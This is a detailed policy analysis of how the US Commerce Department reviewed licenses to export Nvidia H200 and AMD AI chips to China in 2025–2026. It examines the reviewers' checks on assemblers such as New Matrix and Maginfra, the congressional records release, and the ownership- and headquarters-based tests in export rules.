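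Nvidia had particular reason to be careful with server makers months before the Times wrote about New Matrix. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to the large American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. These are allegations, and Supermicro is a far more substantial business than New Matrix. Warren asked Nvidia's board whether its audit committee had reassessed the company's customer checks since the indictment, and whether any outside auditor had ever examined them.

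### How banks identify owners

Banks face a similar conflict, since they too make money from the customers they are supposed to screen. US law addresses this partly through a Treasury rule in force since 2018. When a bank takes on a company as a customer, it generally has to identify one person who controls the company and every person who owns 25 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies. The bank must then verify those people's identities, for instance from passports. Bank examiners check that it has a working procedure.

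Under the January rule, the exporter must find out where the ultimate parents of remote users are headquartered, but none of the nine certifications requires it to name the people who own the buyer. BIS could ask for those names during its review or make them a standard part of the application.

The bank rule also has weaknesses. A bank can usually accept the customer's word about who the owners are unless it has reason to doubt it, so a front company can name someone who holds the shares for another person. An owner with 24 percent doesn't have to be named unless that person also controls the company. Applying the rule to New Matrix would probably have produced the names of its main owners, but the exporter or BIS would still have had to research those people's other companies to find the reported connection to Wise Road.

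## How the government reviewed the applications

Once an exporter files an application, BIS has nine days to return it, ask for missing information, or refer it to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which share in the decision. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, gives those departments the right to see any application and sets the deadlines for everyone involved.

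### From BIS to the other departments

A licensing officer at BIS checks that the application is complete, confirms how the export rules classify the chip, and sends the case to the departments with an initial analysis. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training courses, reports that all three departments provide classified assessments of H200 sales and had about 30 days to complete them, which matches the deadline in the order.

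The order makes it easier for a department to support an application than to oppose it. If a department misses its deadline, BIS can treat it as having no objection. A department has to give reasons and a legal basis to recommend denial, but not to recommend approval. These rules make sense for routine goods, because otherwise a department could hold up an exporter indefinitely by doing nothing. But they also meant that no department outside Commerce had to write down why it believed a company like New Matrix was genuine.

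### When the departments disagree

If the departments disagree with each other or with BIS, the case goes up through a series of committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS licensing officer | 9 days |
| Referral | Defense, State and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days |
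| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days |
| Final appeal | The president | None |

A department that loses at one of the three committees has five days to appeal to the next level. Including those days, the time limits add up to 90 days, the longest an application should take to reach a decision or the president. The 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for certain things, such as more information from the exporter.

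The chair of the Operating Committee decides cases like this one after hearing from the departments, without a vote. A Defense reviewer with doubts about New Matrix could therefore lose even if State and Energy shared them. The reviewer would then need an assistant secretary at Defense who was willing to appeal. The final appeal would go to President Trump, who had announced the H200 sales himself. An official could reasonably have decided that an obscure server assembler wasn't worth an appeal. Nobody has reported whether any department objected to New Matrix or Maginfra.

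Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). J News Network is an Ohio news site and the article's byline is "Automated Staff Reporter", but it gives more detail from the licensing records than most of the coverage. If BIS registered the application that day, it had until December 28 to refer it, the departments had until about January 27 to respond, and the 90 days ended on March 19. The January 2026 rule took effect during this period, so the departments would have started their review under a presumption of denial and finished it under case-by-case review, and Nvidia would have had to add the new certifications during the review.

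### The possible outcomes

BIS can end a review in several ways.

- It can approve the license, usually with conditions. These can limit the quantity, require reports, or exclude one of the parties named in the application. A license normally lasts four years.
- It can return the application without action, for example because the exporter left out information.
- It can send the exporter a notice that it intends to deny the license, with its reasons. The exporter then has 20 days to respond before the denial becomes final.

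An exporter that loses can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, currently Jeffrey Kessler.

The conditions can determine whether an assembler is cleared. Suppose Nvidia applies to sell chips to an internet company and names three server makers that might do the assembly. BIS could approve the sale but exclude one of the three. If it approves the application as written, it clears all three, even if the reviewers looked only at the internet company. New Matrix could have got its clearance this way without being the main subject of a review.

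### What the reviewers can find out

BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis looks into the foreign parties to a sale. It can check their names against an internal watch list, search US export filings for earlier shipments to them, and read reports of past visits by American officials. It can also ask the intelligence agencies what they know. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff have representatives on the Operating Committee, though they don't vote.

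The reviewers may have had classified information about New Matrix that reporters could not find. It might have shown that New Matrix was a real business with a workshop somewhere else, or it might have confirmed the suspicions about Wise Road.

The reviewers probably found very little about New Matrix. The company was so new that it likely had no earlier US shipments and no record of an official visit. An analyst who searched for it would have reported no adverse information, but the same search would give the same result for a company invented the week before. For a company this new, the useful searches are on the people behind it.

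Reviewers also have to judge the risk of diversion, which depends on more than the buyer's record. They can consider how badly other parties want the goods, how easily someone could move them, and how well the recipient could protect them. The first two factors raise the risk for AI chips, whoever the buyer is, because blacklisted Chinese organizations had been trying to get Nvidia's chips for years and a truck can carry several million dollars' worth of servers.

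### The records released in November 2026

License applications are normally confidential under the Export Control Reform Act, but a congressional committee can publish information from them if it decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to do so on November 19, 2026, Inquisitr reported. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, has sponsored a bill that would let Congress block sales of AI chips to China, so he had an interest in how the records were seen. He was also criticizing an administration of his own party.

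The release included the committee's own summary, titled "ECRA Information Disclosure", and a BIS summary, dated May 11, 2026, of its decisions since December 2025. In that period, exporters asked to sell 3,444,160 H200 and MI325X chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5 percent, in 21 applications. Nvidia got approval for 579,868 chips, about two-thirds of those approved, and AMD for 300,000.

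Four large companies attracted most of the attention.

| Approved buyer | Chips | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

More than two-thirds of the approved chips were for buyers other than Tencent and Alibaba (the last row), and these buyers deserve more attention than they have received. Tencent and Alibaba are large public companies whose business anyone can look up, so any little-known company would be among the others.

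The BIS summary also leaves out later approvals, because it is dated May 11 and BIS kept clearing companies after that day. The Times reported that New Matrix got its permission earlier in 2026 but didn't give a month. If BIS gave it after May 11, the summary would not include it. For the same reason, the 879,868 chips are not a total for the year.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The four companies in the table had approval for 272,000 chips between them, or 30.9 percent. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former official who had opposed the H200 decision, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips. He said it cast doubt on whether Commerce had done "any serious national security review". (The 30 percent refers to approvals. The share of actual deliveries could be quite different.)

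His criticism depends partly on when the Pentagon listed each company. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. It called its listing a mistake, but the reviewers certainly knew about it. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the 2025 list. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon listed some approved recipients only after BIS had cleared their licenses. So companies on the list at the time of approval accounted for at least 17 percent of the approved chips, and for up to 31 percent if the Pentagon listed any of the other three before their approvals. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the full 272,000 chips to companies on the list.

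The dates are a weaker defense than they look, though. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had written to Congress in October that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all belonged on the list. The Defense Department, which reviews H200 applications, had therefore already reached a conclusion about the three companies when those applications arrived, whether or not it had published it.

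The January rule requires the exporter to certify that the chips aren't for a military end user, yet BIS approved sales to Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. This was legally possible because the two terms have different definitions. The Pentagon's list can include a commercial company that contributes to China's defense industry, while under the export rules a military end user is one that belongs to the armed forces or supports particular military uses. Tencent could meet the first definition without meeting the second. Someone in the review still had to decide that this difference was enough to justify approval.

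### The "low" diversion ratings

According to Inquisitr, the committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". This wording attributes the ratings to the applications, which exporters write, so it doesn't show that BIS's reviewers considered the risk low.

The ratings probably came from the exporters, though no published account establishes who made them. They cover every application, including requests for about 2.6 million chips that BIS had not approved by May 11. If government reviewers had rated each case themselves, they would surely have rated at least one of those requests above "low", whereas an exporter has a reason to choose "low" every time.

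If Nvidia assigned the risk ratings, they are poor evidence that BIS was careless, because they don't show that its reviewers agreed with them. They are better evidence of how Nvidia rated risk, since it apparently put Tencent and an application involving New Matrix in the same category. Whoever assigned the ratings, they can't help reviewers decide which applications to examine more closely if they are all the same.

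### Whether the approved licenses name New Matrix

News reports on the records have conflated the claim that Nvidia named New Matrix in applications with the stronger claim that BIS approved licenses naming it.

The published accounts of the records support only the weaker claim. J News Network reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary names Maginfra, New Matrix and a third company, Aivres Systems. According to that report, the summary says all three appeared on multiple Nvidia applications and that public reports had raised questions about their diversion risks. The committee also described "requests by NVIDIA to depend on possible chip-smuggling fronts" in Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies. That phrase fits assemblers or other middlemen better than buyers, and it refers to what Nvidia requested.

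Mast was just as careful on this point. Although he called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies", which goes further than the evidence from their offices, he said it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms". He had the records and every reason to announce an approved license naming New Matrix. His "if" suggests that the documents he had didn't connect the approvals to the middlemen. For example, a summary that lists approvals by buyer would leave out assemblers.

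The evidence that BIS cleared New Matrix comes from the Times report that Times of AI summarizes. The records make that report more believable because they confirm that Nvidia put New Matrix forward, but they don't independently confirm the clearance. The evidence for Maginfra is similar but rests on less reporting. No approval has been reported for Aivres.

Aivres and Maginfra, two of the three names that worried the committee, both have links to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company. Aivres is a California server maker that used to be called Inspur Systems, and Maginfra reportedly shares patents and staff with Inspur. A reviewer who handled one application at a time might not have noticed the connection, but someone who listed all the assemblers on Nvidia's applications and looked up each one would have had a much better chance.

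### Did BIS rubber-stamp the applications?

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". BIS had already told the Times that it carefully reviews every application. After the release, a spokesperson added that several agencies consult on decisions and that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals. The Commerce Department also said the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

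The consultation took place, but the executive order requires it, so it doesn't show how closely anyone examined the applications. The mention of denials is more useful because, if BIS refused some applications, it was not automatically approving all of them. The public doesn't know how many it refused or why.

#### The gap between requests and approvals

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, made the best-known case for BIS. He said the agency had approved "about one out of every four" and was not approving everything "willy nilly".

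His fraction is right for chips but may be badly wrong for applications. BIS could have approved every buyer and still cleared only a quarter of the chips by allowing each buyer fewer than it wanted. The committee's figure of 21 is the number of approved applications. Calculating an approval rate would also require the number that BIS refused, returned or had not yet decided.

A standard limit seems to explain much of the reduction in quantities. Alibaba's approval covered exactly 75,000 chips, which The Next Web had reported as the maximum per license. Tencent's covered twice that number, and AMD's total was four times as large. This pattern suggests that officials applied a fixed maximum rather than judging each buyer separately, though it could be a coincidence.

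Tencent's case shows how much a limit could reduce the number of chips approved. Nvidia asked for 445,000 H200s for Tencent in one application, and BIS approved a total of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The difference accounts for at least 295,000 of the chips BIS did not approve, or more than a tenth of the gap between requests and approvals, even though BIS did not turn Tencent away. Exporters may also have asked for more than they expected to get.

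The gap is good evidence that BIS limited the volume of sales, which addresses part of McGuire's original worry about how much computing power China would gain. It is weak evidence that BIS checked who the buyers were, and it provides no information about the assemblers, whose names could appear on an application for any quantity.

#### Time, staff and workload

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, defended the process by saying that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year". Only about five months passed between Trump's announcement on December 8 and May 11, so that can't be right for the approvals in the BIS summary if he was counting from the announcement. He may have been counting later approvals, or the discussions before the announcement.

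BIS was slow to process license applications of all kinds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* described the 2025 license backlog as reportedly the worst in 30 years. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said that whole sectors were seeing "no movement". In September 2025, The Wire China reported that tens of thousands of applications were stuck and that specialist staff were leaving. The delays continued into 2026. An opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), cites an August survey by the council in which many companies reported long waits. Of those, 82 percent said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to fill the order instead.

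BIS had also lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, a Tom's Hardware article that relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than 20 people. Meanwhile, the agency had taken on tariff investigations and reviews of AI chip exports.

This backlog shows that the agency does not approve everything automatically, but a long wait does not necessarily mean a long investigation. An application can wait four months for a signature without anyone learning anything about the buyer.

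The staff shortage also does little to excuse missing something about New Matrix. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The 21 applications it approved for H200s and MI325Xs over five months equal about a fifth of the number it handles in one day. These were among the agency's most politically sensitive licenses, and BIS could have assigned a person to each.

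The loss of expertise is a more plausible problem. Tracing a Beijing company's owners takes someone who reads Chinese and knows how company registrations work, and judging whether the company could build servers takes an engineer. After cuts at several government bodies, including the National Security Council, a former official told The Wire China that the situation was like trying to "build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". None of the reporting shows whether BIS had lost the people who would have checked New Matrix.

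#### Pressure from above

Kessler's predecessors rarely weighed in on individual license applications, Transport Topics reports, but he has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and now has a computer system for doing so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word as well. Several people familiar with the matter said these arrangements contributed to delays.

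The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressured his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Without this report, the veto would suggest that applications were not rubber-stamped, since a veto can only stop a license.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kessler could have held back most licenses while speeding up the ones the president had promised. A licensing officer who knew that Kessler would see every decision, and that he wanted these approved quickly, would have had little reason to spend another two weeks investigating an assembler's ownership. This is a guess, and nobody has reported that Kessler or anyone else told reviewers to ignore a concern about New Matrix.

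Kessler's role also weakens the appeals process. A company can appeal a BIS denial to him as under secretary, but if he approved the denial, he would be reviewing his own decision.

Nvidia had its own access to the top of the department. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a semiconductor trade group's lobbying campaign of nearly $10.5 million to keep technology sales to China open. Sources said he spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Lutnick often wanted the last word on licenses, and New Matrix's doubters had no comparable access. Lobbying for a policy is legal and ordinary, and the report doesn't connect Teter's calls to a particular license.

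BIS does not always control its own policy either. When it issued its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, it said that Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Agencies don't usually say that someone else wrote their rules. The statement concerns a rule and not a license, but it fits with other evidence that officials above the licensing officers were making decisions about China and chips.

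BIS limited the number of chips, took months to decide, and apparently refused some applications, so "rubber-stamping" is the wrong word for its review overall. The charge is much more plausible for the checks on assemblers. BIS has said that it reviews all applications, but it has not described anything it did to find out who New Matrix was.

### What the records leave out about the reviewers' reasons

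The published records list the approved licenses as "approved, not shipped". That status doesn't show why the government approved them, and several very different reviews could have led to it.

The reviewers may have looked only at the buyer and never researched New Matrix. They may have searched for it, found nothing and taken that as a good sign. They may have found its owners' connections to Wise Road and decided that conditions on the license would control the risk. Or a department may have objected and been overruled. In the first two cases, the reviewers would have failed to check properly. The third would be a debatable judgment, and the fourth would mean that the checking worked but did not stop the license.

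The departments' recommendations, the conditions on each license, and any notes from the Operating Committee could help distinguish between these possibilities. But a department doesn't have to give reasons for recommending approval, so the file on New Matrix could be nearly empty even if someone had reviewed the company carefully.

BIS could fix this part of the process for AI chips with little added work, because it expected few extra applications under the January rule and the same assemblers appear on several of them. It could require a short written reason for accepting every foreign company named on an application, including the assemblers, and have its own analysts rate each company's risk of diversion. It could also stop counting silence as consent when a party is less than, say, three years old. A determined official could still approve a bad license, but would have to give written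 reasons under their own name.

For now, the denials that BIS says it reported to Congress may be the best evidence. BIS has to give an exporter its reasons when it denies a license, so the files on those denials should include them. If BIS refused an assembler for being too new or having no premises, the clearance of New Matrix would be very hard to explain.

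## Tracing who owns and controls a buyer

Checking a buyer's name against the Entity List works only if the name is already on it. The End-User Review Committee adds names by majority vote of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury. They need "specific and articulable facts" about what a company has done or is likely to do, and New Matrix was so new that it had done very little.

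Setting up a company also takes much less time than listing one. Kharon, a firm that sells ownership research to exporters, found a company formed one week after BIS listed a related firm, Beijing E-Science. Kharon also describes owners who pass their shares to relatives or close associates while the companies keep using the same addresses.

Before September 2025, the Entity List's restrictions covered a listed company and its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. BIS admitted in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could exploit this by creating new companies to deceive exporters, and that it had often needed to issue further rules to add those companies by name.

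### From the company to the people behind it

An investigator who can't rely on a company's name has to look up its people, usually starting with China's public company register. The register gives every company an 18-character code that stays the same if the company changes its name. An entry normally shows the company's founding date, registered address, legal representative (the person who can sign for it), directors and shareholders.

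The investigator then looks up each shareholder. If a shareholder is a Chinese company, its own entry lists its shareholders, and the investigator follows the chain upward until it reaches people, a government body, or a company registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands, where shareholders aren't made public. For each person, the investigator looks for other companies where they hold shares or a post. The Times connected New Matrix to Wise Road in this way. Times of AI reports that two of New Matrix's primary owners "appear in the records" of companies connected to the fund and its founder, Li Bin.

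Names are a serious source of error at this stage. Li Bin of Wise Road and Li Bin, the founder of the electric-car maker Nio, have the same name in Latin letters but write the second character differently in Chinese. Many people's names match even in Chinese characters, and the public register doesn't give identity numbers that would tell them apart. An investigator needs a second match, such as a shared address, phone number or business partner, before concluding that two entries concern the same person.

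Other records can supply that match or reveal connections other than shareholdings. China's patent office publishes each patent's applicant and inventors, along with the date of any change in ownership. Those records should show what kind of patent sharing connects Maginfra to Inspur. Job advertisements and government procurement notices can show what a company actually does.

When a shareholder is an investment fund, the investigator also has to find out who manages it, because the company register may show only the fund's name. Investors in a private equity fund typically supply nearly all the money, but a manager with a stake of perhaps 1 percent decides what to buy. A Chinese industry association keeps a public database where investigators can look up the manager. This step matters for New Matrix because Wise Road is a private equity firm.

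None of these records will show a private agreement to hold shares for somebody else. Since November 2024, China has required companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them, but it makes that information available to government bodies and banks, not the public.

### What foreigners can still see

Chinese corporate records have been harder to access from abroad since about 2022. The official register is often difficult to open, and several Chinese companies that sell the same data in searchable form have cut off or restricted overseas customers. Researchers inside China also face risks. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees.

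Still, the Times obtained enough of the records in 2026 to trace New Matrix's owners. The Wire China used procurement records and WireScreen, a commercial database of Chinese companies, to look for links between Nvidia's partners in China and military buyers. It could only include partners whose procurement records were in the database, so a partner's absence from its chart doesn't show that it has no such links. The US government can buy the same data. Someone at BIS who read Chinese well could probably have repeated the Times's search on New Matrix within a few days.

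### The affiliates rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS began applying the restrictions on Entity List parties to any foreign company that those parties own 50 percent or more of, even if the company itself is not listed. This affiliates rule also covers companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by certain sanctioned parties. BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury, which had long used it for financial sanctions, so that exporters could build on checks they were already making.

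Ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed owners count together. Three examples show how the arithmetic works.

| Who owns the buyer | What counts toward 50 percent | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| A listed firm owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer | The holding company's full 50% | Yes |
| Two listed firms own 30% and 25% | 30% + 25% = 55% | Yes |
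| One listed firm owns 49% | 49% | No |

The rule applies to one company at a time. In the case with the holding company, the listed firm owns 60 percent of the holding company. Because that is more than half, the holding company is restricted too, and its whole 50 percent stake in the buyer counts toward the threshold. Multiplying the two stakes gives 30 percent, which is the listed firm's economic share of the buyer, but the rule doesn't use that figure. The red flag that BIS added with the rule, which the law firm MassPoint quotes, also covers unlisted owners that are restricted because of who owns them.

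This method can give odd results. Suppose the listed firm owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the buyer. The listed firm's economic share of the buyer would rise from 30 to 49 percent, but the rule would no longer cover the buyer.

The two owners with 30 and 25 percent don't have to work together, or even know each other. If BIS applies different restrictions to them, the stricter ones apply to the buyer.

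A listed company with a 49 percent stake could appoint all of a buyer's directors, and the Affiliates Rule still wouldn't cover the buyer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that BIS deliberately counts ownership and not control. BIS does treat a large minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a red flag that calls for more research. If the exporter finds an innocent explanation, it can go ahead with the sale.

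The rule required exporters to find out who owned the other parties to a sale, and BIS could hold them liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of its stake had to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exemption. A license application had to name the listed owner, give its percentage stake and explain how the exporter had worked out that figure.

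An H200 buyer in China needs a license with or without the rule, so the rule would mainly change how BIS judged the application. Reviewers would have to apply the policy they use for the listed owner. The exporter would also have trouble certifying, as the January 2026 rule requires, that the sale complied with the restrictions on listed parties.

### The suspension and its extension

The rule was in force for six weeks. The United States and China agreed on a trade truce in the fall of 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year from November 10. President Trump announced the H200 decision the following month, so the rule has never been in force while BIS reviewed an H200 sale under the new policy.

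The one-year suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but on November 5 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice extending it until January 10, 2027. The Times published its article on New Matrix two days later. The rule, including its new red flag, is therefore still suspended and will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

China made a matching move on November 9, when its commerce ministry said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US companies and organizations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry linked this decision to the latest round of trade talks with Washington. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce.

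The timing suggests that the rule has become leverage in the trade talks, and that its future depends more on those talks than on whether it works. BIS had asked whether 50 percent was too high, and it received 29 public comments on the rule. In the extension notice, it said it had not considered them and would do so in later rulemaking.

### Why Washington listed Wise Road and Inspur

BIS added Wise Road to the Entity List in December 2024. It said the firm had helped the Chinese government try to acquire foreign companies with sensitive chip-making technology in order to move them to China. The best-known example is Magnachip, a chipmaker that operates in South Korea. Wise Road agreed to buy it for $1.4 billion in 2021 but gave up that December after US officials found that the deal threatened national security.

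BIS put Inspur on the list in March 2023, accusing it of obtaining American technology to support China's military modernization. PC Gamer, citing The Wall Street Journal, says Inspur was accused of working on military supercomputing projects. BIS did not add six of Inspur's subsidiaries until March 2025. For those two years, the old standard let exporters treat any legally distinct subsidiary as an ordinary customer. Had the affiliates rule been in force, it would have covered the majority-owned subsidiaries from the day BIS listed Inspur.

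The two listings raise different worries about an H200 license. Wise Road was listed for buying companies, and it has no obvious use for AI servers except to sell or lend them to someone else. Inspur builds servers and had customers waiting for them. If Maginfra were acting for Inspur, the chips would have an obvious use in servers for those customers.

### Would the rule have caught New Matrix or Maginfra?

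On the published evidence, the affiliates rule would not have covered either company.

At New Matrix, the reported link is two owners who also appear in the records of other companies. If those owners are people, the rule would count their shares only if they were subject to the restrictions themselves, and no report says they are. Their past or present business with Wise Road would not change the percentage. Listing a fund doesn't list its founder, so shares that Li Bin owned personally would also count only if the government had listed or sanctioned Li too.

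If the two owners are companies, the rule could apply, but only if Wise Road owns enough of them. Suppose each holds 30 percent of New Matrix. Their combined 60 percent would count only if Wise Road owned at least half of both companies. If it owned at least half of only one, only 30 percent would count, and New Matrix would stay outside the rule.

An ownership threshold is a poor way to find a private equity firm's influence. A fund manager like Wise Road can decide what its funds buy while owning a tiny part of them, so it could direct a company without owning anything close to half of it.

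Maginfra is further still from the threshold because its reported links to Inspur are through patents and staff, which the rule doesn't count. Even if Inspur supplied every engineer at Maginfra, the rule wouldn't cover the company as long as listed parties owned less than half of it.

The rule might still have helped indirectly. Nvidia, or whoever filed the application, would have had a legal duty to find out who owned New Matrix, with penalties for a mistake. It would probably have commissioned an ownership search, and a good one would have turned up Wise Road, a red flag the exporter would have had to resolve. But a search limited to counting shares could have ended with the names of the two owners and the finding that neither was on a list.

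The rule fits Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang better because their reported ties to Chinese military suppliers are through ownership. If those suppliers are on the Entity List and hold half of each company's shares, the rule would cover both companies.

US law also prohibits an exporter from going ahead, whatever the ownership percentages, if it has reason to know that a company is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed party to get around the restrictions. ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS pointed this out in its guidance on the affiliates rule, but the prohibition is older than that rule and isn't affected by its suspension. It is the closest match to what the two analysts suspected of New Matrix. But enforcing it requires proof of both the arrangement and what the exporter had reason to know, whereas an ownership percentage can come straight from a register.

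### How Inspur's American business became Aivres

Aivres is the best-documented example of an Inspur business continuing under another name. It was still called Inspur Systems when BIS added Inspur to the Entity List in March 2023. In its interim report that August, Inspur's main publicly traded company called its wholly owned American unit Aivres Systems, according to Asia Times. The company's annual report, published the following April, no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations.

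The business itself kept the same offices and workforce, according to an account of a New York Times investigation in the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror. The Times found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. Over $3 billion of that was servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Customers for those servers included the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Alibaba.

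Aivres's present ownership is unclear, though many reports call it a subsidiary of Inspur. Company filings show that Inspur owned all of Aivres in mid-2023, some months after the blacklisting. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held a stake of about a third, which Asia Times describes as a stake in Aivres and PC Gamer as a stake in Aivres's parent company. Some Chinese commentators claim, without citing any announcement, that the state-owned company China Greatwall Technology now controls Aivres completely.

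A one-third stake would be too small to bring Aivres under the affiliates rule, and a larger stake wouldn't either, because Aivres is based in California. The rule restricts exports to foreign companies, and Kharon notes that it doesn't apply to US-based companies even if listed parties own more than half of them. Nvidia could therefore sell Blackwell chips to Aivres without an export license. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said in response to the Times that the company sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with the export rules.

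Reports also differ about what happened to some of Aivres's servers. Asia Times, citing the Journal, says some were diverted into China. Tom's Hardware, also describing the Journal's findings, says a Jakarta company operated about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented access to them. Lawyers said this was legal at the time. The Tom's Hardware account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and explains why the lawyers saw no violation.

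Aivres's history shows that a business with Inspur's people could change its name, drop out of Inspur's published accounts and remain a major Nvidia customer for years. This doesn't prove anything about Maginfra, but a reviewer who knew it would have had good reason to ask who controlled another server company with Inspur's patents and staff.

### The headquarters test

BIS also applies a test based on where a company is headquartered, regardless of ownership percentages or lists. Since 2023 it has required a license to export advanced AI chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. BIS therefore treats a Malaysian data center that belongs to a Shenzhen company as Chinese. Asia Times reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 making this explicit.

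The test avoids much of the work of tracing owners. An exporter needs to identify the buyer's ultimate parent and its headquarters, but doesn't need to know whether the parent is on any list. A new subsidiary therefore can't avoid the test by being unlisted. BIS relied on the same idea in its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for recipients that have an American ultimate parent. Aivres's sales to Southeast Asia would now generally need a license unless the recipient qualified for that exception.

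The headquarters test helps BIS identify which sales to review, but it would not have singled out New Matrix. Every buyer in China already goes through license review, and the test can't distinguish Baidu from a shell company when both are Chinese. It therefore doesn't help BIS decide which buyers to refuse.

It also needs an identifiable ultimate parent. If no shareholder owns a majority, or if the founders hold their shares through companies in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, two careful lawyers might disagree about where the headquarters is.

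### Two Nvidia customers in California

The test's biggest gap is inside the United States. In November 2026 CBS News published an investigation of two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California, Aivres and the San Jose data-center company RiCloud AI. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* that C4ADS, the nonprofit that had traced chip shipments through Vietnam and India, did the analysis at CBS's request.

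RiCloud belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is headquartered in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later a "preferred" partner with better access to chips and support. RiCloud was even younger when Nvidia accepted it than New Matrix was when Commerce reviewed it.

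If RiCloud were in Singapore, the headquarters test would require a license for every advanced chip that Nvidia shipped to it. But a sale from one California company to another isn't an export, and Faisal reports that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings. The affiliates rule doesn't require a license either, both because RiCloud is American and because there are no reports that Yuxing is on the Entity List.

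CBS found other details that would make an investigator curious. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. The $120 million deal was worth nearly 200 times the whisky importer's profit the year before, which was $609,000. Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree in national defense mobilization from a Chinese military college.

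The lease deserves more weight than the degree. Where someone studied is a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence that the army controls a company. A whisky importer with almost no profits would have to find money for the servers and someone to use them, and that other party might be the real customer. None of this shows that RiCloud broke the law or that its chips went to China, and CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

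Yuxing is a public company, and investigators needed no secret sources to find out that it owned RiCloud. The difficulty was that no rule required Nvidia to do anything about the ownership once they had traced it.

### Shares or control

With a share threshold, exporters who have accurate ownership figures can add them up and know whether they may sell, and those with the same figures will get the same result. But the owners the threshold is meant to catch can also work out how to stay below it. An owner with 60 percent can sell 11 percent to a cousin, and the rule will no longer cover the company, even though the same person is still in charge.

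A control test would depend on who appoints the directors, who provides the money, who gives the instructions and who gets the product. It could cover an owner with a 49 percent stake and a loyal board, a fund manager with a 1 percent stake, or a relative who holds shares as a favor. On the reported facts, it is the only one of these tests that could plausibly have covered New Matrix or Maginfra, if the suspicions about them are right.

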